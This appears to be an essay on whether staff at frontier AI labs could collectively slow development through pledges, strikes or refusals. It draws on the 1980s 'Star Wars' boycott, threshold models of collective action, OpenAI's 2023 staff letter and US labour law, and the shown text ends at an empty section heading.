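The result also depends on how much the researchers want their own lab to win. If they cared only about avoiding disaster, finishing first would be worth 0 to them and they would gain nothing by continuing, whatever the probability. But they may want to win for unselfish reasons. A researcher may believe that her lab would be more careful than its rivals with a very powerful system, whereas in the story of the bus it makes no difference who is pushing.

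### Who is left after the cautious people stop

The people who worry most about the danger are the most likely to stop work. Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers would object to a risky training run. If 20 of them resign, only 10 of the remaining 80 would object, and their share falls from 30 to 12.5 per cent. Managers may also start to turn down applicants who seem likely to resign for the same reason. A strike does less of this damage, because the strikers mean to return.

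How much a lab loses when cautious employees leave depends on what they were doing there. According to Coxon, whom Bengio quotes, many at Anthropic had accepted the race with an "atmosphere of almost resignation" and tried to make their own work as safe as possible. Such people do little to slow the company down, so it loses little restraint when they leave. But they may notice faults in a model that a less worried colleague would miss.

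The same problem arises between companies. If staff are most likely to stop work at the lab most worried about safety, a stoppage there would give the lead to a lab that worries less. The commenter who estimated the two-to-five-month gap concluded that a year-long pause would need help from people at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

If a careful lab stops and a rival takes the lead, the added danger depends on how much safer the careful lab was. If it had an 8 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival had a 10 per cent chance, a few useful months of delay might be worth letting the rival lead. If the figures were 2 and 20 per cent, the delay would have to achieve a great deal to outweigh the added risk. Nobody has reliable figures. People who think, as Bengio does, that no company is ready will expect a small difference, while those who joined a lab because they trusted it more than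 the others will expect a large one.

### Safety work during a stoppage

If everyone at a lab stops work, that includes the people who monitor how its models behave. Models already in use keep running, and new faults can appear as customers find new uses for them. If some staff keep working and the company continues training, it may end up with a more capable model that fewer people have tested.

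Strikers can reduce this danger by exempting safety work, much as striking hospital staff keep emergency departments open. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* says participants could go on holiday or unpaid leave, or turn up and refuse to work on anything except safety.

In practice, it is hard to separate work that protects the public from work that helps the company launch a model. Safety staff who find a fault in an unreleased model do both, because they show the company what to fix before launch. If they refuse to test the model, managers must either delay it or release it untested, so refusing works well only at a company that would choose the delay. Continuing to monitor models already in use is less risky, although safety staff may need help from the people who trained those models. A strike could therefore exempt monitoring, incident handling and the engineers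 whom the monitoring team needs to consult.

### A strike that depends on the rival's staff

If the main problem is that rivals carry on, employees could promise to stop, but only if the rivals' staff do the same. Stop the AI Race, a group whose July 2026 protest in San Francisco drew about 400 people, wants the chief executive of every major lab to make a similar promise to pause if all the others credibly do so. Financial Express (2026) reported that no company had directly responded to the group, though Hassabis had answered "I think so" in January when a journalist asked about a collective pause.

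Alexander wants employees to make the deal themselves. In Astral Codex Ten, he uses the example of a looped transformer to answer a manager who says that OpenAI must build this hard-to-monitor design before Anthropic does. If Anthropic's staff promise to strike should their own company build one, neither company has to fear that the other will gain an advantage from the design, and both can do without it.

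A manager can grant this demand, unlike "stop until AI is safe", and the people who would have to build the model would be the first to know if the company broke its promise. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* describes a broader version, in which researchers halt a category of work until they can be confident that it is safe.

Alexander concedes that even with an agreement between groups at two labs, Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer. He hopes the agreement would become a standard for other companies or a starting point for governments. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge that would take effect only once a set number of employees had signed at each of seven companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI. Signers would then stop capability work for some months. This would affect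 every major rival, but if too few people signed at any one of the seven companies, nobody would have to stop.

Employees also need to know what is happening at the other lab, but a researcher who tells a competitor's staff about an unreleased design may be giving away trade secrets. An independent auditor could make this exchange unnecessary. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for AI developers, describes one version of its scheme in which a single auditor evaluates models from several companies, and all of them agree to pause if any model fails. Employee groups could likewise agree to strike if the auditor publishes a failing verdict.

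### Whether the law would allow it

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, so Altman and Amodei would take a legal risk if they privately agreed not to build a certain kind of model. Alexander claims that negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than those between companies, and that workers could therefore make deals when "executives' hands are tied".

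This claim rests on a real exemption. Under the Clayton Act of 1914, human labour is not an article of commerce. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court protected a union's strike from antitrust prosecution, provided the union acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labour groups. Employees who refuse a design because they fear it will speed up the automation of their jobs fit this description fairly well. It is less clear whether the exemption covers employees whose only reason for refusing is to protect the public.

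The exemption is weakest when workers and employers act together. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), New York electrical workers joined local manufacturers and contractors to keep equipment made elsewhere out of the city. The Supreme Court ruled that the union lost its exemption by taking part in the businesses' scheme. This is a problem for Alexander, who recommends organising even to employees who trust their company, because a union would give its managers more options. If Altman encouraged his staff to obtain a promise from Anthropic's staff that he could not lawfully obtain from Amodei, a court might well treat it as a deal between the companies. Alexander admits in a footnote that his example may "straddle the border of legality", especially if it looked like an unspoken deal between the two executives.

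The rules on secondary strikes are a smaller obstacle in his example. US law forbids a labour organisation to pressure one employer to stop doing business with another. In 1982 the Supreme Court applied this ban to dockworkers who had refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan, even though their motive was political. Anthropic employees who struck over Anthropic's own model would be pressuring their own employer over its own conduct, which is not a secondary strike. Staff at a cloud company who refused to serve Anthropic until it dropped the model would be at much greater risk of breaking this law. DeepMind's London staff work under British law, which does not protect strikes in support of workers at another company.

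Alexander is not much worried about losing in court. He expects the publicity to help and any penalties to be weak, and he thinks AI might match human abilities before a case ends. He may underestimate the penalties, because people who win a private antitrust case in the United States can recover three times their losses.

### The physicists who refused "Star Wars" money

In the 1980s, American scientists organised a large joint refusal of funding from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". This huge research programme grew out of President Reagan's 1983 call for a defence against nuclear missiles. The magazine Physics Today reported that two physicists, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund, began to circulate a petition against it in June 1985. Those who signed promised not to seek or accept SDI money. According to the text reproduced by the American Physical Society (APS),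 they also hoped to "persuade the public and Congress" to withhold support.

By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including majorities in 59 physics departments, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. At the country's top 20 physics departments, 57 per cent of the faculty had signed. Kogut, one of the organisers, wrote in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* that the total later reached nearly 7,000, including 21 Nobel laureates.

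The pledge did not leave the programme short of researchers. The chief scientist of the SDI office told reporters that it would have no impact "whatsoever", and that most of the signers worked in fields the programme didn't need. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the number of applicants supports him. *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* (Los Angeles Times, 1986) reported that the office had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of that year and could afford to fund only a tenth of them. If half the proposals had been withdrawn, the office would still have had five for every one it could fund. Gronlund herself conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

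The pledge was also hardest to sign for the people whose refusal would have mattered most. Scientists at government and industrial laboratories had little control over where their funding came from, so for some of them signing would have been close to promising to resign. Physics Today reported that a group of them instead circulated a letter to Congress that expressed concern about SDI but did not commit anyone to refuse the work.

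The campaign may have had more effect on the programme's budget. Physics Today reported that Reagan asked for $5.35 billion for the 1987 financial year and Congress approved $3.5 billion, although the head of the programme had warned that even a $1 billion cut would do major harm. Kogut claims that the campaign convinced many members of Congress that SDI was dangerous. But according to the Los Angeles Times (1986), members of the Senate committee that first cut the request cited pressure on the budget and growing doubt that the system would work. *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*, by Scribner, links the doubts about the technology to studies by scientific experts. The thousands of physicists who turned down money probably made those doubts more believable, though the record doesn't show how much. The committee's reduced figure was still 28 per cent higher than the year before, so at most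 the campaign helped to slow the programme's growth.

Many physicists who opposed SDI still supported some research on it. In a survey of 549 members of the American Physical Society, 54 per cent thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction and 29 per cent disagreed, but 77 per cent favoured basic laboratory research on it. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the boycott organisers' concern about the programme's goals but urged "extreme caution" about putting pressure on colleagues.

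Researchers at a frontier lab have one advantage over the physicists, because their employer does not have ten qualified applicants with finished proposals for every project. But the physicists could appeal to a Congress that voted on SDI's budget every year, whereas the labs get their money from customers and investors. The physicists also had only one programme to stop, and if Congress had cancelled it, no rival American company would have gone on to build the missile shield.

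## Why colleagues hold back and what brings them to join

University physicists could turn down "Star Wars" money and keep their jobs, but a researcher who stops work at a frontier lab may lose hers. The risk is lower if many colleagues stop with her, because managers can dismiss one person much more easily than four hundred. She therefore has a reason to wait and see what the others do, which creates what social scientists call a coordination problem. If everyone waits, nobody stops, even if most of them would gladly do it together.

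### How one missing person can end a strike

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, presents a simple model of this problem. Each person in the model has a threshold, the number of others who must join before she will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if nobody else has, while someone with a threshold of 30 waits until 30 others have acted.

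Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

Now suppose someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1. The first window still breaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters and sees only one, so the riot ends with a single participant. The two crowds share 99 members, yet a reporter would probably describe the first as a violent mob and the second as peaceful people with one troublemaker.

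If only one person at a lab joins a strike, the organiser can't conclude that the others don't care. One more willing colleague might have been enough to bring in the rest. A huge turnout is also hard to interpret, because most of the strikers may have joined only because others did.

Granovetter also modelled crowds of 100 in which thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. When the thresholds are close together, almost nobody joins. As they spread out, the number who join rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly all 100 at a standard deviation of a little over 12. The average threshold is the same throughout, but the wider spread puts enough people at the low end to lead the others to join.

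In the model, everyone can see how many others have joined, and each person who has joined carries the same weight. At a lab, a famous researcher's name may persuade people who would ignore twenty names they don't know. Staff may also have no idea how many colleagues are willing to act.

### Why support can look smaller than it is

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for misstating one's views in public because one thinks they are unpopular. He used it to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the governments' opponents. People who disliked their government praised it in public, and each took the others' praise as sincere. Once some had protested openly without being punished, others admitted what they thought, and support for the governments collapsed within weeks.

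Suppose thirty people at a lab would each sign a call for a pause if they expected at least twenty others to sign. If each believes only five colleagues agree, nobody signs, and the lack of signatures seems to prove them right. An anonymous poll that found thirty willing signers could lead all thirty to sign without anyone changing their mind about AI.

Colleagues can hold back even when no manager has threatened them. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind wrote on LessWrong that they had felt a vague fear of speaking publicly, often without any particular consequence in mind. The fear was strongest at OpenAI, and it persisted even during a period when they hardly cared whether they stayed or left.

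But colleagues who stay silent may also disagree. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*, citing Axios, reported in November 2026 that researchers and executives were divided over whether to continue developing the most advanced models. In a team where everyone talks about catastrophe, someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may also hide that view and pretend to agree.

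The "Pacing the Frontier" letter shows how hard it is to gauge support from signatures. Using staff numbers from LinkedIn, Mowshowitz found that 1,095 of about 26,000 staff at the companies he checked had signed, or 4 per cent. At Google and DeepMind, only 1.9 per cent had. The organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so many others may never have been asked. The 96 per cent who didn't sign include an unknown mix of people who disagreed, people who were afraid to sign and people who didn't know about the letter.

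### What staff told each other in September 2026

In a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, a dozen employees at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google described private conversations among staff when Coxon resigned from Anthropic. These took place in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, and many of those taking part wanted to organise to make people more aware of the risks. In one group chat at Anthropic, an employee wrote of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying." Another approved of him taking the group chat public.

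The members of that chat already knew they agreed, but they lacked a colleague who would say so outside it. Within days, others spoke publicly. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone. Connor Leahy, whose organisation ControlAI lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist, and that there was now "a bit of a dam break".

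This fits Kuran's theory well, because each person who speaks makes speaking less risky for the next. But some of the speakers may also have become more worried. Coxon said the Hugging Face attack in July had increased his concern, and the whole industry had seen the same news. A dozen sources can't show how common these views were among thousands of employees, especially as people who join chats about AI safety are likely to be worried already.

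Posting a warning is also much easier than stopping work. Two of the newspaper's sources said some staff joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Someone who readily signs letters may still have a very high threshold for joining a strike.

### Whether a dozen respected insiders could change a lab

Commenters on LessWrong have debated how much a few people could achieve by speaking out. One side wants lab researchers to say publicly that they would rather everyone stopped, including their own company. One commenter on this side thought that even 12 respected people at one lab could make it more acceptable for their colleagues, and eventually the company's leaders, to say the same. Opinion might shift inside a lab sooner than in government, because colleagues know a researcher well enough to believe her fear of AI is real, whereas politicians can assume that someone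 who builds AI for a living doesn't really fear it.

A safety researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that public warnings from safety staff would work. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of modern AI, already gives them, so the researcher thought a handful of less famous names would add little. Most safety researchers have no public profile, and the colleagues they hope to persuade wouldn't notice their public statements. A memo or a comment in a company-wide channel would reach those colleagues at less risk. The researcher didn't expect a lab to fire people for speaking out, since that would create martyrs, but feared that senior managers would come to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them.

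The former OpenAI and DeepMind employee had once agreed with this but no longer did. This person argued that most people in a company follow what others treat as acceptable to say, and very few act on their own view of the danger. Those who work quietly through managers may therefore strengthen the taboo they hope to weaken. The DeepMind researcher replied, in effect, that someone who states her true views in a channel all staff can read is not being quiet.

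Events in September give some support to the case for speaking publicly. Private conversations had been going on for months, but colleagues at several labs began to speak out only after Coxon's public statement. Hubinger and Kirsch did so before Amodei published his essay calling for slower progress, so they weren't just following a chief executive. But most of those who spoke already worked on safety. The report contains no evidence that they won over the engineers who train more capable models, and a stoppage would need those engineers.

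### OpenAI in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive because it no longer had confidence in his leadership. Greg Brockman, the company's president, resigned the same day. Over the weekend, employees and investors tried and failed to get the decision reversed.

On Monday, OpenAI staff sent the board a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and then resigned. They also wanted Brockman back and asked for Bret Taylor and Will Hurd to become independent directors, according to Mobile World Live. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported that about 500 people had signed at first. McKay's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* updated the total during the day, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm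 in face of staff revolt* (2023) gave the end-of-day count.

| Monday 20 November 2023 | Signers | Share of about 770 staff |
|---|---|---|
| At the outset | about 500 | 65% |
| 11:45 | over 650 | 84% |
| 14:11 | over 700 | 91% |
| 18:58 | over 737 | 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

Altman was chief executive again by 22 November. Brockman also returned and Taylor joined the board, but Hurd did not, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, kept his seat. The staff therefore won their main demand without having to resign. WBUR's *OpenAI is a threat to labor*, a commentary that uses an earlier count of over 730 signers, calls the letter one of the most successful collective actions in the tech industry. It says the board probably would not have given way without the letter. Investors were pressing for the same thing, but they had already done so all weekend without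 success, which supports this view.

Granovetter's model helps explain the speed. The letter began with about 500 names, so anyone with a threshold below 500 could sign at once. Several executives signed early, so staff had little reason to fear that their managers would punish them. One was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had briefly been interim chief executive after Altman's dismissal. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed too, although as a director he had voted to remove Altman.

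Signing also carried little financial risk. The signatories told the board that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, and Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Salesforce was also trying to recruit them. Refusing to sign might have cost them more. Staff were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a valuation of $86 billion, and Fortune (2023) considered the sale almost certain to fail unless Altman returned. Fortune's reporter also understood that a venture capital firm had helped draft the letter.

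The signatures don't show what the signers privately thought of Altman. Murati and Sutskever had both raised concerns about him with the board before his dismissal, and both signed to bring him back. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Others may have signed to protect the share sale, or because nearly all their colleagues had signed by Monday evening.

### Why a stoppage for safety is harder

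Staff who went on strike over safety would be acting against their own financial interests, since a strike could lower the value of their shares. In 2023 they could protect a payout by signing. They would also be opposing their managers, who were mostly on their side in 2023.

The Microsoft offer would also be hard to reproduce. Rival labs would hire striking researchers, but to do the work that the strikers think is too dangerous. A researcher who wants AI development to slow down achieves little by threatening to continue it somewhere else. She would need an offer from a different kind of employer, such as a university or a safety institute, and few of these can match a lab's pay.

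*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* points out that many employees might resist a pause even if the company wanted one. They could continue the forbidden work in secret, or leave and speed up a competitor. Managers who expect a pause to anger many staff have a strong reason never to begin one. The post therefore recommends that labs plan how to keep staff who work on capabilities happy during a pause. A lab could also pay staff more in cash and less in shares, so that they would lose less if work stopped.

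Another difficulty is that colleagues who all want "more safety" may disagree over what would count as enough, whereas everybody at OpenAI could see whether Altman was chief executive again. OpenAI staff also only had to sign a letter and get through a few tense days, while a strike might last months.

Well-paid tech workers seldom organise. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, Andrias reports that 1.3 per cent of workers in US professional and technical services belong to a union, against 6 per cent in the private sector as a whole. The usual explanation is that tech workers are paid well, believe in the company's mission and identify with its managers. Andrias argues that belief in the mission can also lead them to act, because people who chose the work thinking technology would help society may feel betrayed when their employer uses it to choose drone targets. She cites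 Google's decision in 2018 not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, after a large staff campaign against it.

A change in conditions can have the same effect. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the industry's image of generous salaries and creative freedom with the mass layoffs, surveillance and opaque management its workers now face. A Meta employee in London told Bansal that until recently most colleagues had accepted high pay and some chance of losing their jobs as "a fair deal". The employee said "now people are ready", after Meta started to record their computer use and moved thousands of them to AI teams.

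Meta's workers were angry about something that was happening to them every day. The danger from a future AI model is harder to see, and employees who doubt it have no reason to feel betrayed. The Hugging Face attack made the danger more concrete, but a stoppage for safety would still need support from many people whose employer treats them well and who are unsure how worried to be.

### Making it easier to join

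A conditional pledge addresses the coordination problem because its signers promise to act only if enough others do. It would have let the riot spread in Granovetter's second crowd, where one person has a threshold of 0 and two people have a threshold of 2. If these three promise to act together, each has two companions, which is enough for all of them. The person with a threshold of 3 then joins, and everyone else follows. However, a pledge doesn't make anyone more willing to act, so one that takes effect at fifty signatures needs fifty people who would each act alongside forty-nine others.

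*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge across seven companies. It would start with a survey to find out whether employees would sign any version and what puts them off. Signers would then give their real names to a secure website, which would confirm where they work. The site would publish only a running total for each company, with the companies' names disguised, and would release the signers' names only if the pledge took effect.

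A running total would let staff see how many colleagues are willing without showing who they are. According to the proposal, the total should also impress governments more than an open letter would, because signers are offering to make a sacrifice. This seems optimistic, since signing confidentially requires almost no sacrifice until the pledge takes effect, and people who are sure it never will can sign quite freely. A low total could also do harm. If it stayed at nine for months, everyone else would conclude that hardly anybody was willing. The website could avoid this by hiding the total until it passed a certain level.

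Keeping the names secret is the hardest part. According to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to confirm a work email address, since the employer may see the message. Encryption could at least protect the names after that. Callisto, a system for reporting sexual assault, alerts a lawyer only when several people have named the same attacker. A pledge could use similar software so that nobody holds a readable list.

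Another variant, which the economist Alex Tabarrok calls a dominant assurance contract, pays signers if too few people join. One version for AI engineers would have committed them to resign together if 90 per cent signed, and paid each signer $500 if fewer did. The payment gives people a reason to sign even if they expect the pledge to fail. But $500 means little to someone with millions of dollars in unvested equity, and it could attract people who want the money but don't intend to resign.

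A narrow first demand can bring in colleagues who would refuse a broad one. "Pacing the Frontier" asked only for the means to slow down later, and its signatories included Amodei and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune. An employee takes hardly any risk by signing something her own chief executive has signed, so her signature is a poor guide to whether she would join an action that he opposed.

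In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggests raising the automation of researchers' own jobs first. He expects this to appeal even to colleagues who don't worry about a catastrophe, and he would let those who find the word "union" too hostile call their group a research council. But people who join to protect their jobs may go back to work once the company guarantees those jobs, even if it doesn't change how it trains its models.

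Respected people can help most by signing early. Mowshowitz noted that far more than 4 per cent of the industry's biggest names had signed the July letter, and a junior employee may well decide that it is safe to follow them. A less prominent organiser can still show colleagues that somebody has started organising. The Meta employee who spoke to Bansal changed their display name on the company's internal platforms to "Union Rep", so colleagues knew whom to talk to, and gave them a target by telling them that 500 sign-ups would be enough for union recognition.

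The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff tries to give employees at several labs this kind of help. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced it on social media two days after Coxon's resignation. The New York Times reported that the group aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers jointly hold companies to their safety commitments. Mishkin asked people thinking of leaving to consider also how they could use their leverage by staying. By November, according to Alexander, the group was supporting interested employees and looking into other ways to organise. Neither the Times nor Alexander says how many members it has or credits it with a concession from any company. Alexander vouches for the organisers, but he also wants them to succeed.

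A group like this can put worried employees in touch with each other before any of them has to speak publicly. It can also tell people at one lab what an organiser at another has learned. But an employee who contacts it has to trust strangers with information that could end her career.

### What an organiser owes colleagues

Colleagues who are asked to stop work may face a much greater risk than the organiser who asks them. Someone with citizenship, savings and vested shares could be out of work for a year without much hardship, but a colleague in the United States on an H-1B work visa would have 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing their job, as *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* points out. The organiser should explain the risks each colleague would face, and say how much she stands to lose herself. If she doesn't know whether the law would protect them, she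 should say that too.

She also has to be truthful about how many people have joined. Granovetter's model shows why she might be tempted to lie. In the second crowd, anyone could have started the riot by telling the people with threshold 2 that two others had already joined. But people's thresholds reflect how much danger they are willing to accept. If colleagues stop work because of a false count and the others don't follow, they face a danger they had decided not to take. Her colleagues would also have good reason to disbelieve her next count, even if it were true.

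Persuasion becomes pressure when an organiser gives colleagues reason to fear refusing. A manager who asks her own team to join does this even if she is polite, because she also decides their promotions. A public list of names can have the same effect. By the end of that Monday in 2023, only 23 people at OpenAI had not signed, and their colleagues could easily have worked out who they were. A confidential pledge avoids this problem, and an organiser can also reduce the pressure by asking each person only once and keeping no record of who refused.

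An employee who thinks AI may kill everyone may be wrong, and her colleagues don't all share her estimate of the danger. Those are reasons not to put social pressure on them to join her, even if a little pressure seems minor to her compared with everyone dying. Pressure also weakens a strike, since people who joined to avoid embarrassment are likely to be the first to go back. She can still ask colleagues to join. Someone who has been worrying alone may be relieved to hear that others feel the same, and can't choose to join them if nobody asks.

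Organisers also have to keep what colleagues tell them private, and to warn them that it may leak anyway. The messages from Anthropic's group chat ended up in a newspaper, so members of such chats should get this warning before they write anything they might regret. Alexander tells employees who want legal advice about whistleblowing to use a personal device without their employer's software. He also warns that companies check how often each person opened a leaked document and suspect people who had complained internally beforehand. One member's leak can therefore bring suspicion on colleagues who knew nothing about it.

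People's circumstances can also change after they promise to join. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes letting signers withdraw their pledge, for instance when they leave the lab. This makes the pledge less of a threat, because a company that hears of it can wait for signers to drop out. But an employee who signs in March may fall seriously ill in June and need her employer's health insurance. An organiser who held her to the promise would be asking her to take a risk she never agreed to.

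## The risk of dismissal and what the law protects

Most private employers in the United States can dismiss someone at any time and for almost any reason. For people who stop work together, the main exception is the National Labor Relations Act (NLRA) of 1935. It protects employees' right to concerted activity for "mutual aid or protection" and makes it illegal for employers to fire them for it.

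The law protects a strike only if the strikers are employees as the Act defines them, act together, have a purpose that concerns them as employees, and stop work in a way the law accepts. Failing one of these tests does not make a strike a crime. Alexander correctly says in Astral Codex Ten that staff can strike over an issue unrelated to their working conditions and lose only their protection against being fired.

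### Which researchers the Act covers

The Act covers professional staff, whatever their pay, but not supervisors. A supervisor is anyone with the authority to use her own judgement to hire, dismiss or discipline other employees, assign them work, or effectively recommend any of these steps. One of these powers is enough. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the Act, has counted people as supervisors even when they spent only 10 to 15 per cent of their time supervising.

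Managers who help make company policy are excluded too. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court treated professors as managers because they in effect decided what the university taught and whom it admitted. But the Court distinguished them from engineers leading a project team, who remain employees even if they plan and direct the team's work. A researcher who decides how to run an experiment is therefore probably covered, while one who helps decide which models the company builds may not be. Directing AI agents shouldn't make anyone a supervisor, since the definition refers to authority over "other employees".

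This is a problem for Alexander's idea that a dozen top researchers could force a lab to negotiate. Many of the researchers a lab most needs probably lead teams and choose whom to hire. If they joined a strike, the company could lawfully dismiss them, though the law would still protect the people who work for them.

### Acting together

Alexander says that two employees standing behind a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" would count as concerted activity. That is roughly right, but concerted activity is not always protected. According to Sheppard Mullin's *The NLRB Confirms that Intermittent Strikes in Furtherance of the Same Goal*, a law firm's commentary, a strike by more than one employee is concerted but unprotected if its purpose or method is improper. Someone who acts alone is covered if she is trying to start group action or is raising a group's complaint. A private sick-out like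 Liguori's would not qualify in the United States.

A strike can be legally protected even if the strikers have no union. In January 1959, seven non-union machinists walked out of a Baltimore workshop because the furnace had broken down and it was bitterly cold. Their employer fired them. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court ruled that the walkout was protected, even though the men had made no specific demand before they left. It also held that it didn't matter whether leaving was reasonable. Researchers with a protected purpose would therefore not have to prove that their fears were justified.

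Whether the group calls itself a union or a research council makes no legal difference, but who runs it matters, because the Act forbids employers to dominate or finance an organisation that deals with them over working conditions. Alexander also urges staff who trust their managers to organise, but they would have to set up the council themselves.

### What the strike is for

*Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) is the leading case on which purposes the law protects. A Texas paper company had stopped employees from handing out a newsletter that criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage and opposed an anti-union clause in the state constitution. The Supreme Court sided with the employees, because workers may try to improve their position through politics as well as by dealing with their employer. But it added that some activities are too weakly connected to employees' interests to be protected.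 The Eastex workers were handing out the newsletter in their own time, so the ruling is less helpful to people who stop work over a political issue.

Concern for the public is often not enough to earn legal protection. In *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the NLRB found that nurses were not protected when they called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they had called for their patients' sake and not to improve their own working conditions. The Baltimore machinists were protected because the cold affected their own working conditions. A researcher who fears for humanity is in much the same position as the nurses.

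Alexander answers that many safety issues are also workplace issues, including whistleblower protection, the staffing of safety teams and the automation of researchers' jobs. The table compares these with a demand to stop training altogether. It assumes that the strikers are employees covered by the law and that they all stop work completely, and only once.

| Demand | Connection with the strikers' own jobs | Could the lab lawfully dismiss them? |
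|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Direct, because it limits when the company can punish them | Probably not |
| More people on the safety team | Direct if the team is overworked; weak if the only aim is a safer model | Uncertain |
| A halt to automating researchers' jobs | Direct, because their jobs are at stake | Probably not |
| A halt to training because AI may kill everyone | Weak, because the danger is the same for people who don't work there | Probably yes |

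Much depends on what strikers ask for, as the staffing demand shows. Safety testers who strike because three people are doing the work of ten are complaining about their workload. But if engineers from other teams join them only because they want the next model tested more thoroughly, the company can compare the engineers to the nurses.

People who mainly fear extinction could also strike over automation, since the NLRB pays more attention to a group's stated goal than to its members' private motives. But the demand has to be genuine. If the company guaranteed everyone's job but the strikers stayed out until it stopped training models, they would be striking over the last demand in the table.

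Alexander doubts that staff could claim extinction as a working condition. He says the law counts a general disaster only if it would harm working conditions more than it harmed everything else. *Eastex* contains no such rule, but his conclusion is probably right. The Act has a separate provision for people who leave work because conditions are abnormally dangerous. The NLRB's guide *The Right to Strike* gives the example of a defective ventilation system in a spray-painting shop. Unlike extinction, that danger was in the workplace, and the workers could have escaped it by going outside.

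### How staff stop work

A selective refusal puts less pressure on a lab than a full strike but carries more legal risk, because US law generally treats it as a partial strike, which is unprotected. The usual reasoning is that employees may stop work and give up their pay, but may not choose which duties to perform while still being paid. Labs could therefore fire employees in California for joining the kind of "research strike" that DeepMind staff have discussed.

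Repeated short stoppages can also lose protection. The NLRB guide describes an unprotected intermittent strike as "a plan to strike, return to work, and strike again". *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices* (Landry, 2016) points out that such strikes are excluded because of their form, not the strikers' aims. In 2019 the NLRB applied this rule to a series of strikes at Walmart. According to Proskauer's *Employer's Discipline of Employees Engaging in Intermittent Strikes Lawful*, even employees who struck for the first time in 2013 were unprotected, because protection depended on the organisers' overall plan. A researcher who joins the third of several planned walkouts could lose her protection in the same way.

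Sharon Block of Harvard Law School argues that the decision could leave many low-paid workers with almost no right to strike. According to the NLRB guide, the agency's General Counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, wants the rule reconsidered, but this is probably the previous administration's position. In 2025 an acting General Counsel withdrew 29 pro-union memoranda, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *2026 NLRB Update* (2026).

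A protest is safer if everyone keeps working. Employees of Ohio Bell, a telephone company, came to work in street clothes because they thought there were too few uniforms. CalChamber's *Legality of Intermittent or Partial Strike* reports that the NLRB found this protest was protected because it was neither a partial strike nor a slowdown.

Strikers must also take reasonable precautions to protect the employer's property from foreseeable, imminent danger. At a lab, this is another reason to keep incident handling going during a strike. Engineers who walked out while an AI agent was breaking into the company's systems would be in a weak legal position.

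### Leaks and public criticism

Employees may discuss their pay and working conditions with each other and with reporters, but a company can dismiss someone for disclosing trade secrets. OpenAI said it dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, but all three dispute this, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). When an employer may have had two motives, the NLRB first asks whether protected activity was one of them. If so, the employer has to prove that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An organiser who passes round a confidential document makes this much easier to prove, because she gives the company a separate reason to fire her.

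Public attacks on the employer's product are risky too. In *NLRB v. Electrical Workers* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who, during a contract dispute, had handed out leaflets ridiculing their station's programmes. The Court found the leaflets, which didn't mention the dispute, disloyal. Mentioning the dispute does not always protect workers. Workers at a Jimmy John's sandwich franchise who wanted paid sick leave put up posters warning customers that sick employees might be making their food. The franchise fired six of them, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the posters were so disloyal that the workers had lost their legal protection.

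A researcher who publicly calls her lab's model a danger to humanity is also attacking its product. Coxon had already resigned when he published his warning. A current employee who does this would be safer if she kept her statements accurate and clearly tied them to a demand about working conditions.

### Replacing strikers for good

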